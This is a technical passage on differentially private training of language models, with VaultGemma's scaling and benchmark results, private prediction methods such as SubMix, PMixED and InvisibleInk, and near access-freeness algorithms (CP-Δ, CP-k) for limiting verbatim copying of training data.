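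For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² operations, the optimal size is about 10 billion parameters under ordinary scaling laws and about 100 million under the private law. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma falls in this range. It has one billion parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, which at its batch size and sequence length comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over its dataset. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

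More computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. The researchers estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take 10²³ operations and data from about a billion people, with ε of about 10. Under the scaling laws for training without differential privacy, only twice as many examples would support a model of about 20 billion parameters.

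Choosing the wrong settings also lowers quality or wastes computation. McKenna and colleagues compared three ways to allocate 10¹⁹ operations when training on data from ten million people. The one closest to ordinary practice, a model of 335 million parameters with batches of about 1,300, did very badly at most values of ε. A run chosen using the scaling law for private training matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

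In these results, quality improves only slowly as ε rises. A developer who wants only to prevent copying of long passages could accept a very large ε, because such passages need far less protection than a person's presence in a dataset does, but this may not recover most of the lost quality. Even at ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like that of private training at ε = 1 than that of ordinary training. By the rule in the previous section, ε = 1,000 would protect only passages of about 490 tokens or more, assuming 3 bits per token, 1,000 guesses and a risk of one in a million.

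The law is based only on runs with a batch of 1,024. The researchers calculated the effect of larger batches rather than measuring it, and they think this may understate the benefit of larger batches. The runs also trained BERT, which learns a different task from a chatbot. The best evidence that the approach carries over is VaultGemma itself. Its developers refitted the law with more careful tuning of the learning rate, and the model's final loss was within 1% of their prediction, although this is only one run.

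### What VaultGemma can and cannot do

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence. Google trained it on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, an open model trained without differential privacy. The developers fit batches of half a million sequences onto 2,048 chips by keeping the sequences short and adding up 64 rounds of gradients before each update.

The scores below are percentages from *VaultGemma*, and the test names come from Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*. Gemma 3 1B is a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2 is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The chance column shows roughly the score expected from random guessing.

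| Benchmark | What it tests | Chance | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA | everyday social reasoning | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
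| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a text | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | recalling facts | near 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The *VaultGemma* paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That looks slightly generous. GPT-2 was six years old at the time, and it beats VaultGemma on three of the six tests they share, although GPT-2 has 50% more parameters. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score is odd, since it is higher than Gemma 3's. VaultGemma scores close to chance on ARC-Challenge, and its BoolQ score is about what a model would get by always answering "yes". VaultGemma beats GPT-2 most clearly at recalling facts, which is also where it is furthest behind Gemma 3.

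In return, VaultGemma showed no memorization in the test described in the previous section. Newer Gemma models memorize less than older ones because their architecture and training have changed, but VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those changes cannot explain the result. Low quality is probably not the whole explanation either, because Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that researchers have extracted verbatim training text, including contact details, from GPT-2.

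According to the company's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply one that occurs in many. An independent test suggests that the effect on knowledge is less simple. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles and asked for the text. A program then split each response into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

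| Share of claims supported (%) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics from after 2020 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science articles created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma, the private model, made more false claims than every ordinary Gemma model. It made things up rather than leaving out what it had failed to learn. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2, whose training data predates the articles. GPT-2's training data may have covered the same subjects, but VaultGemma probably trained on the articles themselves and seems to have gained little from them.

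Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise in private fine-tuning flattened their models' predictions, shifting probability from the right token to others. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also flattens predictions but keeps the tokens' ranking the same. Private training sometimes changed the ranking too, and false claims became more common on the topics where it did.

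The privately fine-tuned models often had a lower average loss on the science articles than the ordinary one, but they got fewer facts right. The scaling law of McKenna and colleagues predicts only the loss, so it may understate how much private training reduces factual accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs (passes over the data) on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, and at ε of 13 or less, the model learned none at any frequency tested. Those thresholds probably do not apply to VaultGemma, whose very large batches dilute the noise far more.

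VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model with private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software used to train it, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but gives VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. Non-private models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so the five-year gap has probably grown.

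### Private fine-tuning and cheaper defences

Private fine-tuning loses less quality than private training from scratch because the model has already learned the language, and the noise affects only what it learns during fine-tuning. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so this approach suits a company that wants to adapt a model to its own confidential records. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a tool that suggests code.

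Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. These are the shares of claims that the real articles supported, in percent:

| Topic | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, ε = 16 | Private, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
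| AI | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

Models fine-tuned privately scored 2.5 to 6.1 points lower than those fine-tuned ordinarily, compared with gaps of 8.7 and 10.9 points between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 on the same topics. Ordinary fine-tuning had added only 4 or 5 points, so the private versions lost most of the benefit. On AI topics at ε = 8, private fine-tuning did not help. The models kept what they had learned in pretraining, since the private and ordinary versions did about equally well on older articles.

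This kind of automatic checking is imprecise, and it agreed only modestly with human annotators on whether the article supported a claim. But the annotators found the same pattern. Among the better AI articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16.

Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) took the same approach to image generation in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, privately fine-tuning a generator pretrained on ordinary photographs. They scored it by FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, they lowered the best FID for private methods from 26.2 to 9.8. A classifier trained on the generated images recognized real ones with 88% accuracy, up from 51%. These results are encouraging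 for synthetic data, but they do not show that anyone could privately train a modern text-to-image generator from scratch.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared private fine-tuning with less demanding defences on the same tasks. One dataset contained student essays with names, email addresses and phone numbers. Another contained medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier. A third contained 2,000 exercises based on job applications. For 1% of the exercises, the correct answer was a random four-digit number that was not in the application, so the model could only memorize it.

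Their own defence, called TRAP, splits the training data in half. It trains a reference model on one half, then trains the real model on the other half with a penalty whenever that model gives a token a higher probability than the reference does. The penalty doesn't apply to anything that can be learned from both halves. The comparison also included LoRA, dropout and Goldfish loss, which leaves random tokens out of training.

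Differentially private training reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model only by losing most of the improvement from fine-tuning. TRAP removed most of the memorization with little loss of quality. On the essays, LoRA also did well, and combining it with TRAP worked best. Most of the other methods hardly reduced memorization. On the random numbers, private training at its loosest setting leaked as much as the weakest version of LoRA. At settings that stopped the leak, its loss was several times higher than with no defence.

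This comparison puts differential privacy at a disadvantage if the aim is to prevent copying. The researchers measured whether a model gave higher scores to secrets it had trained on than to similar ones it had not. This resembles a membership test, which is a much stricter standard than blocking extraction. The datasets were also small, which makes the noise relatively large.

TRAP does not offer a guarantee either. If the real model's probability for a token never exceeded the reference's by more than a fixed amount, its probability of producing a whole passage would also have a limit, but the penalty only discourages larger gaps. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. Their results show that the guarantee lowers quality much more than methods that work in tests but offer no guarantee.

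### Must an accurate model memorize?

Better algorithms may reduce these losses, but Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason to think that some loss is unavoidable. If a program is trained on n photographs to name birds, a few species may be common while many others appear only once or twice. A species that appears once may be so rare that nobody will ever submit another picture of it, or it may account for about one photograph in n and so will turn up again. The training data don't show which is true, so the program does best by memorizing the label.

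Feldman turned this into a theorem. Let α be the true frequency of a species, drawn from some known spread of frequencies. The expected frequency of a species that appeared exactly once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Any learner's error exceeds the best possible error by at least τ₁ times the number of one-off training examples (the only ones of their species) that it mislabels, plus similar terms for species that appear twice or more. When the distribution of species has a long tail, τ₁ is around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If 200,000 of a million training photographs are one-offs and τ₁ is half of 1/n, a learner that mislabels all the one-offs has an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the best possible.

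The theorem assumes that knowing the label of one species doesn't help predict the label of another, and that many groups have frequencies near 1/n. If the tail is short, or if the examples that appear only once are mostly mistakes and oddities that never recur, ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. Language probably falls between these cases, since rare words and facts share a lot of structure with common ones.

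Differential privacy conflicts with this kind of memory only when ε is small. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely species, so a program that never saw a one-off photograph would name its species correctly 0.1% of the time. Under pure DP at ε = 1, training on the photograph can raise that to at most 0.27%, so the program still incurs nearly the full penalty for not memorizing it. At ε = 8 the limit is above 100%, so the definition no longer prevents the program from learning the label.

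A label chosen from 1,000 holds about 10 bits of information, while a 100-token passage of a novel may hold 300. In principle, a guarantee could be loose enough for a model to learn rare labels but still strict enough to block verbatim passages. DP-SGD seems to prevent more learning than the guarantee requires. The GPT-2 models of Ramesh and colleagues learned none of the invented facts at ε = 13, although the definition of differential privacy would allow them to at that value.

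Feldman's theorem implies that an accurate model must remember the labels of some unusual examples, such as the name of a rare bird, but not that it must be able to reproduce the examples themselves, whether photographs or text. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) came closer to the question of copying in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They found prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must retain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. But these tasks are specially defined, and the result concerns what the model stores, not what it outputs.

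Memorization can be useless for accuracy, as it was for the random numbers in the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. Each number belonged to one applicant, so memorizing it could not help the model with anyone else. When TRAP removed most of the model's memory of the numbers, the loss on new examples rose by only a few thousandths of a nat. Memorizing most pages of a novel is similarly unhelpful, because their exact wording rarely appears in new text. Verbatim memory does help a model predict lines that people keep quoting, but those lines usually occur many times in the training data.

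## Adding noise to predictions instead of to training

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the model's weights, so it holds even against someone who has a copy of the model. Users of a commercial chatbot normally see only its answers. If the weights stay secret, a developer can train without noise and make the answers private instead, which is called private prediction. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) formally defines this as requiring the complete record of queries and answers to satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to the training data. This must hold for any sequence of queries, even if the user chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.

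The basic method splits the data into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each part, and adds random noise when combining the models' predictions. Each training item can influence only one model, so an answer that all the models agree on reveals little about any single item. This works well for questions with one right answer that most of the models find. When the models often disagree, hiding the influence of any one model takes much more data.

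Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, ran the first empirical comparison of private prediction and private training, and found that private training did better in a wide range of settings. Language models have an advantage, however, because they already sample their tokens at random, and a system can use that randomness for privacy.

### Making one token private

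Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, use an existing model to write artificial versions of sensitive texts, such as customer reviews. They do not train the model on the reviews but put them in its prompts. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the sensitive texts into separate batches of about s = 250.
2. Put each text in a batch into its own prompt with a request for something similar, followed by whatever the system has written so far.
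3. Run the model on all 250 prompts. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.
4. Shift each run's scores so that the highest equals c, and raise any score below −c to −c.
5. Average the scores across the runs, divide by a temperature τ, and pick a token with probability proportional to e^score.
6. Charge the token to the privacy budget, add it to all 250 prompts, and repeat.

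*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) presents this loop as a template for a family of methods that differ in how they choose the token.

Adding or removing one text changes each average score by at most c/s, or c/(sτ) after dividing by the temperature τ. That changes e^score by a factor of at most e^(c/(sτ)). The total used to turn these values into probabilities changes by at most the same factor, so no token's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2c/(sτ)). Amin and colleagues got good text with s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2. Each token then has ε = 0.04, so one text can change its probability by up to about 4%.

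An earlier method added Gaussian noise to the probability of every token. Amin and colleagues calculate that this method would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, to give equivalent protection. With that much noise, fewer than 1% of 30-token passages would contain no random wrong tokens, even if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1 before the noise was added.

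### How the budget adds up

Adding up 0.04 over a 500-token answer gives ε = 20. A tighter method tracks a quantity ρ, which for each token is

ρ = ½ · (c/(sτ))² = 0.0002

The values of ρ add up across tokens, and the total converts to ε = ρ + √(4ρ·ln(1/δ)). For 500 tokens, ρ is 0.1 and ε is about 2.45 at δ = 10⁻⁶. If the system keeps answering users from the same 250 texts, the total grows:

| 500-token answers | Total ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
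|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 33.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 174 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 102,000 |

A fixed collection of synthetic texts avoids this growth by using each batch only once. Suppose a company splits 100,000 reviews into 400 batches and generates one 500-token text from each batch. Every review affects only one of the 400 texts, so ε is still 2.45 for the whole collection. Answering 400 users from a single batch would raise ε to about 87. A chatbot could answer each user from a new batch, but it would run out of batches after 400 answers.

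The post-processing property also lets the company publish the synthetic reviews or train other models on them without further loss of privacy. A chatbot can therefore use private prediction indirectly, by consulting synthetic documents when it answers questions. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) generates a document collection for this purpose.

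The proof for the whole collection assumes that each text's batch depends only on that text. Amin and colleagues instead shuffled the texts into batches of equal size in their experiments, so the stated guarantee does not strictly cover those runs.

Some tokens, such as the brackets and field names in a database record, can be predicted without sensitive data. Amin and colleagues therefore also run the model on a prompt without sensitive text. If a noisy comparison shows that this public prediction is close to the private average, the system takes the next token from the public prediction. The total privacy loss then depends only on the number of tokens taken from the private average, which can be as low as 20% of the output for highly structured data. In a test on film records at ε = 1, this method raised the share of well-formed records from 81% to 96%, and the number of records generated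 from 94 to 893.

### Variants for language models

SubMix, by Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), protects the data used to fine-tune a model. It divides the data into parts and fine-tunes two models on separate halves of each part. If the two models predict similar next tokens, SubMix relies on them. If they differ, one of them may have memorized something, so SubMix gives more weight to a public model that never saw the private data. Once any part has used up its privacy budget, SubMix uses only the public model.

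PMixED, which Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) introduced in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, trains 80 small LoRA add-ons on separate parts of the data. For each token, it includes each add-on with a probability of 3%, so it uses 2.4 of them on average. About 9% of the time it selects none and uses only the public model. PMixED mixes each selected prediction pᵢ with the public prediction p₀:

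λ·pᵢ + (1 − λ)·p₀

PMixED chooses the largest λ that keeps each mixture within a set distance of p₀, then averages the mixtures and samples a token. The developer must fix the total number of tokens in advance, because it divides the privacy budget equally among them.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) needs less computation than the method of Amin and colleagues. A model's scores mostly reflect general knowledge of language, which the model has without seeing any sensitive text. InvisibleInk therefore clips only the difference between the scores with and without that text. These differences vary about a tenth as much as the scores, so a much lower clipping limit does little harm, and the same privacy requires about an eighth as many texts per batch. InvisibleInk also rules out unlikely tokens, which would otherwise make long passages incoherent. It chooses the allowed tokens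 using only the scores computed without the sensitive text, so this step does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) also improves the method, by putting similar texts in the same batch. The method can use a median instead of the average, but then the developer learns ε only after generating the text.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) use a different kind of guarantee in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. They train 128 add-ons, each on a random selection of about half the records, and secretly choose one as the real model. All 128 vote on every token, and the system adds noise to the real model's vote according to how much they disagree, with no noise if the vote is unanimous. The guarantee limits how much the answers reveal, on average, about which model is real, and therefore how well an attacker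 can guess whether that model trained on a particular record.

The table compares one result for each method. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal in nats, so lower is better. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles real ones, so higher is better.

| Method | Guarantee | Output covered | Model runs per token | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubMix | ε = 2, on a different scale | 1,024 tokens | 17 with eight parts | perplexity 26.9 (public model 37.5, ordinary fine-tuning 20.0) |
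| PMixED | ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1,024 tokens | about 3.4 | perplexity 31.95 (public model 38.63, ordinary fine-tuning 25.11) |
| Amin and colleagues | ε = 1 | 90–1,500 short texts | about 250 | 78.7% accuracy in sorting news with 64 synthetic examples (84.7% with real ones, 24.8% with none) |
| InvisibleInk | ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 texts of up to 500 tokens | 8 | MAUVE 72.0% (68.6% without private texts) |
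| Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani | membership guesses at most 51.08% correct | 1,000,000 tokens | 129 | 74% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning |

SubMix's ε = 2 is a weaker guarantee than it appears, because Ginart and colleagues measure ε by Rényi divergence, an average-like distance. The standard conversion gives an ε of about 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their definition is also looser than ordinary differential privacy, since when SubMix stops using private data can reveal a little about that data.

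PMixED's budget of 1,024 tokens covers only two 500-token answers. Flemings and colleagues say the limit on queries may be the method's biggest weakness, although extending the budget to 8,192 tokens raised perplexity by only 1.6. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani set PMixED and their own method to the same bound on membership guesses, PMixED kept at most 56% of the possible improvement, and 1% to 3% over a million tokens.

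In InvisibleInk, most of the text quality comes from the public model. Using seven private medical notes per text raised the MAUVE score by only about 3 points at ε = 10. At ε = 1, the score was 66.9%, lower than the public model's score without notes. Using 31 notes per text at ε = 10 raised the score to 75.0% but took four times as much computation.

Comparisons with private training give mixed results. PMixED's perplexity was about one point better than DP-SGD's on the same Wikipedia text. Amin and colleagues found that private fine-tuning produced better synthetic data from a full dataset. But with only 1,024 news articles and ε = 1, 16 examples from private prediction gave a classifier 80% accuracy, compared with 68% for examples from private fine-tuning. Private prediction has to protect only the few examples it generates, while private fine-tuning has to protect every output the model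 could produce, which is hard with so little data.

*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) describes a method called EPSVec, which measures how a model's internal activity differs between sensitive texts and the model's own writing. EPSVec adds noise to this difference once and uses the result to steer every later token, so the privacy loss doesn't depend on how much text the model generates.

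### What private prediction does about copying

For a chatbot with a million users, the accumulated ε overstates the risk of verbatim copying. In the example with ε = 0.04 per token, one reference text can make any 500-token answer at most e²⁰, or about 2²⁹, times as likely. Suppose the references include a page of a novel, and that without it an answer would contain a certain passage from that page with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰. With the page included, the probability is at most about 2⁻²⁷¹. If a million users send the same prompt, the expected number of copies is still below 2⁻²⁵⁰.

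This calculation applies to prompts that don't depend on the passage. A user who builds each prompt from earlier answers could gradually collect information about the passage, and only the accumulated budget limits how much. The accumulated budget also matters to people who want to hide that their data is in the collection at all.

Like private fine-tuning, these methods do not protect the public model's own training data. SubMix and PMixED protect only the fine-tuning data, and InvisibleInk and the method of Amin and colleagues protect only the texts in the prompts. A developer who wanted to prevent copying would therefore need a public model trained without the protected works.

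A system can also hide whether a work was in its training data and still output copies of it. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made half of their 128 models memorize a planted text. Attackers could not tell whether the real model was one of them, but the system output the text at essentially the same rate either way. Ordinary differential privacy protects better against copying because it compares the system with one in which none of the models had seen the text. Ginart and colleagues tested SubMix on planted codes of two to five digits. An ordinary fine-tuned model revealed at least 90% of them, while SubMix blocked the attack even at ε = 100, where the guarantee is far too weak to rule it out.

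The main practical advantage over private training is that the developer doesn't have to retrain a large model. The method of Amin and colleagues can produce some text within minutes, and the developer can remove a work from the references just by leaving it out of future prompts. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes near access-freeness, which also limits outputs rather than weights but needs no added randomness.

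The guarantee holds only if the developer keeps the underlying models and data secret. SubMix's fine-tuned models and PMixED's add-ons come from ordinary training, so anyone who obtains them can try to extract whatever they memorized. To preserve the guarantee, the developer cannot publish these models or add-ons, or let customers fine-tune them and use the results without the private sampling step.

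## Near access-freeness: staying close to a model that never saw the work

Private prediction limits all the information that answers reveal about a training item, which is more than copyright law requires. In 2023, Vyas and colleagues proposed near access-freeness, a definition meant only to prevent copying. Infringement requires access to the work, so they compare the real model with a safe model that had no access to it. If the two give almost the same outputs, the real model is hardly more likely to copy the work than the safe model is to match it by chance.

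### The definition and the event bound

For each protected work C in the training data, the developer names a safe model, written safe_C, that trained without C. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the real model answers prompt x with output y. The real model is k-near access-free, or k-NAF, if its output distribution diverges from safe_C's by at most k bits for every prompt and every work. If the developer uses max divergence, this means that for every output y,

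p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x)

Now let E be any set of outputs, such as all those that a court would consider substantially similar to C. Adding up the inequality over every output in E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E|x)

Under the event bound, the real model's chance of copying is at most 2^k times the safe model's chance of producing the same copy by accident. For this bound to guarantee a risk below one in a million in one response, the passage must have a surprisal of at least k + 20 bits under the safe model.

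The proof works for any set E, so it does not depend on the definition of substantial similarity. But a wider definition raises the safe model's own probability of a match. Assuming a vocabulary of 32,000, a 100-token passage with 300 bits of surprisal has about five trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Even if the safe model assigned each variant the same probability as the original, their total probability would be about 2⁻²⁵⁸. With k = 20, their total probability under the real model would be at most 2⁻²³⁸. There is no comparable estimate of how often a safe model would, by chance, retell the work's plot in new words.

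The bound also gives little protection if the prompt contains the work. A safe model asked to repeat a pasted page will repeat it, so the real model may do so too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

With KL divergence, the event bound needs an extra condition. Suppose the log-ratio between the two models stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then

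p(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · safe_C(E|x) + δ

In the earlier example of a model that outputs a memorized passage once in a hundred responses, the log-ratio is far above its average in exactly those responses. δ is at least 0.01 in this example, so the bound allows the copying.

The definition leaves the choice of safe model open. The most direct choice is to retrain without C, but that takes a separate model for every protected work. A developer could instead train one safe model on a small, fully licensed dataset, or on data older than the work. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) object in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that this freedom makes k unreliable as evidence, because a developer with more resources could train a better safe model and report a smaller k for the same product.

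### How it differs from differential privacy

Differentially private (DP) training limits what the weights can reveal, whereas NAF limits only the outputs. A model could hold its entire training set in its weights and still be near access-free, as long as its outputs stayed close to the safe model's. As with private prediction, NAF's guarantee therefore does not cover someone who obtains the weights or fine-tunes the model. Nor does it address the claim that the weights themselves are a copy. Saha, Huang and colleagues build a rival framework around that claim in *The Access–Similarity Lens*.

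NAF also permits a small leak, whereas a privacy guarantee may have to rule it out. A few bits of a novel are not a copy of it, and the US Copyright Office does not protect titles or short phrases. A k of 10 or 20 bits can therefore be strict enough for long passages.

NAF sets only an upper limit on each output's probability, and this is the difference from DP that matters most for quality. Suppose a model trained on a certain photograph outputs it 1% of the time, and a model trained without it does so 0.01% of the time. A near access-free system can cut the rate to about 0.01%. DP also prevents an output from becoming much rarer than it would be with the photograph in the data. Under this two-sided limit, a system that had to stay close to both models could do no better than 0.1%, a factor of ten from each. NAF needs no added noise because it lets a system suppress whatever only one model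 has learned.

A system with pure DP is also near access-free, with k = 1.44ε bits, if the safe model comes from the same private procedure without the work. The reverse does not hold, so NAF is the weaker guarantee. It is appealing because it might reduce quality less than DP.

### Sharding and CP-Δ

Vyas and colleagues avoid training one safe model per work by splitting the data. They assume that each protected work appears in only one training item, which requires removing duplicates first (works that appear in more items need more shards). The developer then:

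1. Splits the training data into two halves that share no items.
2. Trains a model on each half by any ordinary method, giving q₁ and q₂.
3. Uses as the safe model for each work whichever of the two did not train on it.

The two models q₁ and q₂ provide a safe model for every work. A system that stays within k bits of both is therefore k-NAF for every work, even though each model may have memorized much of its own half.

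The simplest way to combine them is an algorithm called CP-Δ, where Δ stands for the chosen divergence. For max divergence, it gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then divides by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

For KL divergence, it uses the geometric mean, √(q₁·q₂), instead of the minimum. Barak (2023), in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, describes memorized items as spikes in each model's distribution. The two halves of the training data share no items, so the spikes are in different places, and both formulas flatten them.

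Suppose each model outputs one memorized item from its own half, C₁ or C₂, with probability 1/2. Otherwise, both sample from the same distribution of ordinary outputs.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | After dividing by Z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never outputs either item, although each of its parts outputs one of them half the time. The geometric mean gives the same result. The value of k is 1 bit because ordinary outputs are now twice as likely as under either part, so none of that divergence comes from copying. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues criticize NAF for counting divergence on all outputs, including those that resemble no protected work.

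The general bound on k depends on how much the two models overlap. Their *total variation distance*, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the total amount by which q₁ exceeds q₂ on the outputs that q₁ favours. Taking the minimum removes exactly that excess from q₁, so Z = 1 − TV. The minimum is never larger than q₁ or q₂, so p is at most q₁/Z and at most q₂/Z. The largest log-ratio is therefore at most log₂(1/Z), which gives

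k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV)

In the example, TV is 0.5 and the bound is exactly 1 bit. Even at TV = 0.99, the bound is only 6.6 bits. If the models have no outputs in common, the combined model is undefined, and no distribution can satisfy the definition for any finite k.

For the geometric mean, the bound is on the KL divergence, which is a weaker protection. It equals −2·log₂(Z), where Z is the sum of √(q₁·q₂) over all outputs. Suppose q₁ outputs a 300-bit passage 1% of the time, q₂ gives it a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, and the two otherwise agree. The minimum leaves the passage at about 2⁻³⁰⁰, while the geometric mean raises it to about 2⁻¹⁵³, even though the KL bound is under 0.02 bits. Both probabilities are negligible, but for a 30-bit phrase the geometric mean would give about 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 330,000.

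### What CP-Δ can cost in quality

Vyas and colleagues prove that the combined model, formed from the minimum of the half-data models q₁ and q₂, is at least as close to each of them as they are to each other. If q₁ and q₂ differ by 1% in total variation distance, the combined model is within 1% of both. If that difference is entirely memorized text, combining the models removes the copying and loses nothing else.

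The baseline in this result is a model trained on half the data. A developer who would otherwise have used all of it might lose more utility, and the theorem does not bound how much more. Running two models for every response also roughly doubles the computation.

CP-Δ also suppresses facts that occur in only one document, much as it suppresses memorized paragraphs. Suppose q₁ learned an obscure mayor's name from such a document and gives it a probability of 0.9, while q₂, trained without the document, gives it 0.001. If both models divide the remaining probability among other answers in the same proportions, the combined model gives the right name about 1% of the time. Differentially private training also loses rare facts, as *VaultGemma* showed, but because of noise in the weights.

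### CP-k: rejecting outputs that depend on one work

CP-Δ is impractical for whole responses because computing Z means adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Vyas and colleagues therefore proposed a second algorithm, CP-k, which checks one response at a time. It can start from any model p, including one trained on all the data:

1. Draw a response y from p.
2. Compute its probability under p, q₁ and q₂.
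3. If log₂(p(y|x)/q₁(y|x)) and log₂(p(y|x)/q₂(y|x)) are both at most k, output y. Otherwise, draw again.

Let ν be the probability that a draw passes. A response can pass only if p gives it at most 2^k times the probability that either half-data model does. Repeating the draw until one passes divides the accepted probabilities by ν, so the final system is near access-free with

k + log₂(1/ν)

bits. Its total variation distance from p is at most 1 − ν, and it needs 1/ν draws on average. If half the draws pass, the guarantee weakens by 1 bit. If one in a thousand passes, it weakens by 10 bits and each response takes about 1,000 draws.

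A stricter threshold therefore doesn't always give a stricter guarantee. When Chen, Kairouz and colleagues tested next-word prediction with a threshold of 1, the true k was still above 1 for most prompts. They found that a higher sampling temperature could reduce k further.

With a moderate threshold, CP-k can keep rare facts that CP-Δ loses. The mayor's name has a log-ratio of log₂(0.9/0.001), or about 10 bits, so it passes a threshold of 20 bits if the rest of the response adds few bits. A 300-bit passage that p outputs 1% of the time has a log-ratio of about 293 bits and fails. The quality baseline is now p itself, as long as few draws fail. But if p is much better than the half-data models, more of its ordinary responses will fail too.

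A smoother version accepts a doubtful response with a probability that falls as the log-ratio rises. If p is q₁ and k is 0, this version reproduces the normalized minimum of CP-Δ exactly, without computing Z. The developer draws responses from q₁ and accepts each with probability q₂/q₁, or always if q₂ is larger than q₁. The expected fraction accepted is 1 − TV, so sampling is quick only when the two models overlap substantially.

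Neither algorithm guarantees one value of k for all prompts. The bound depends on how much the models disagree on a given prompt, and it can be very loose when the prompt brings out memorized text. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, uses this gap, along with repeated queries, to construct near access-free models that still copy.

### The first experiments

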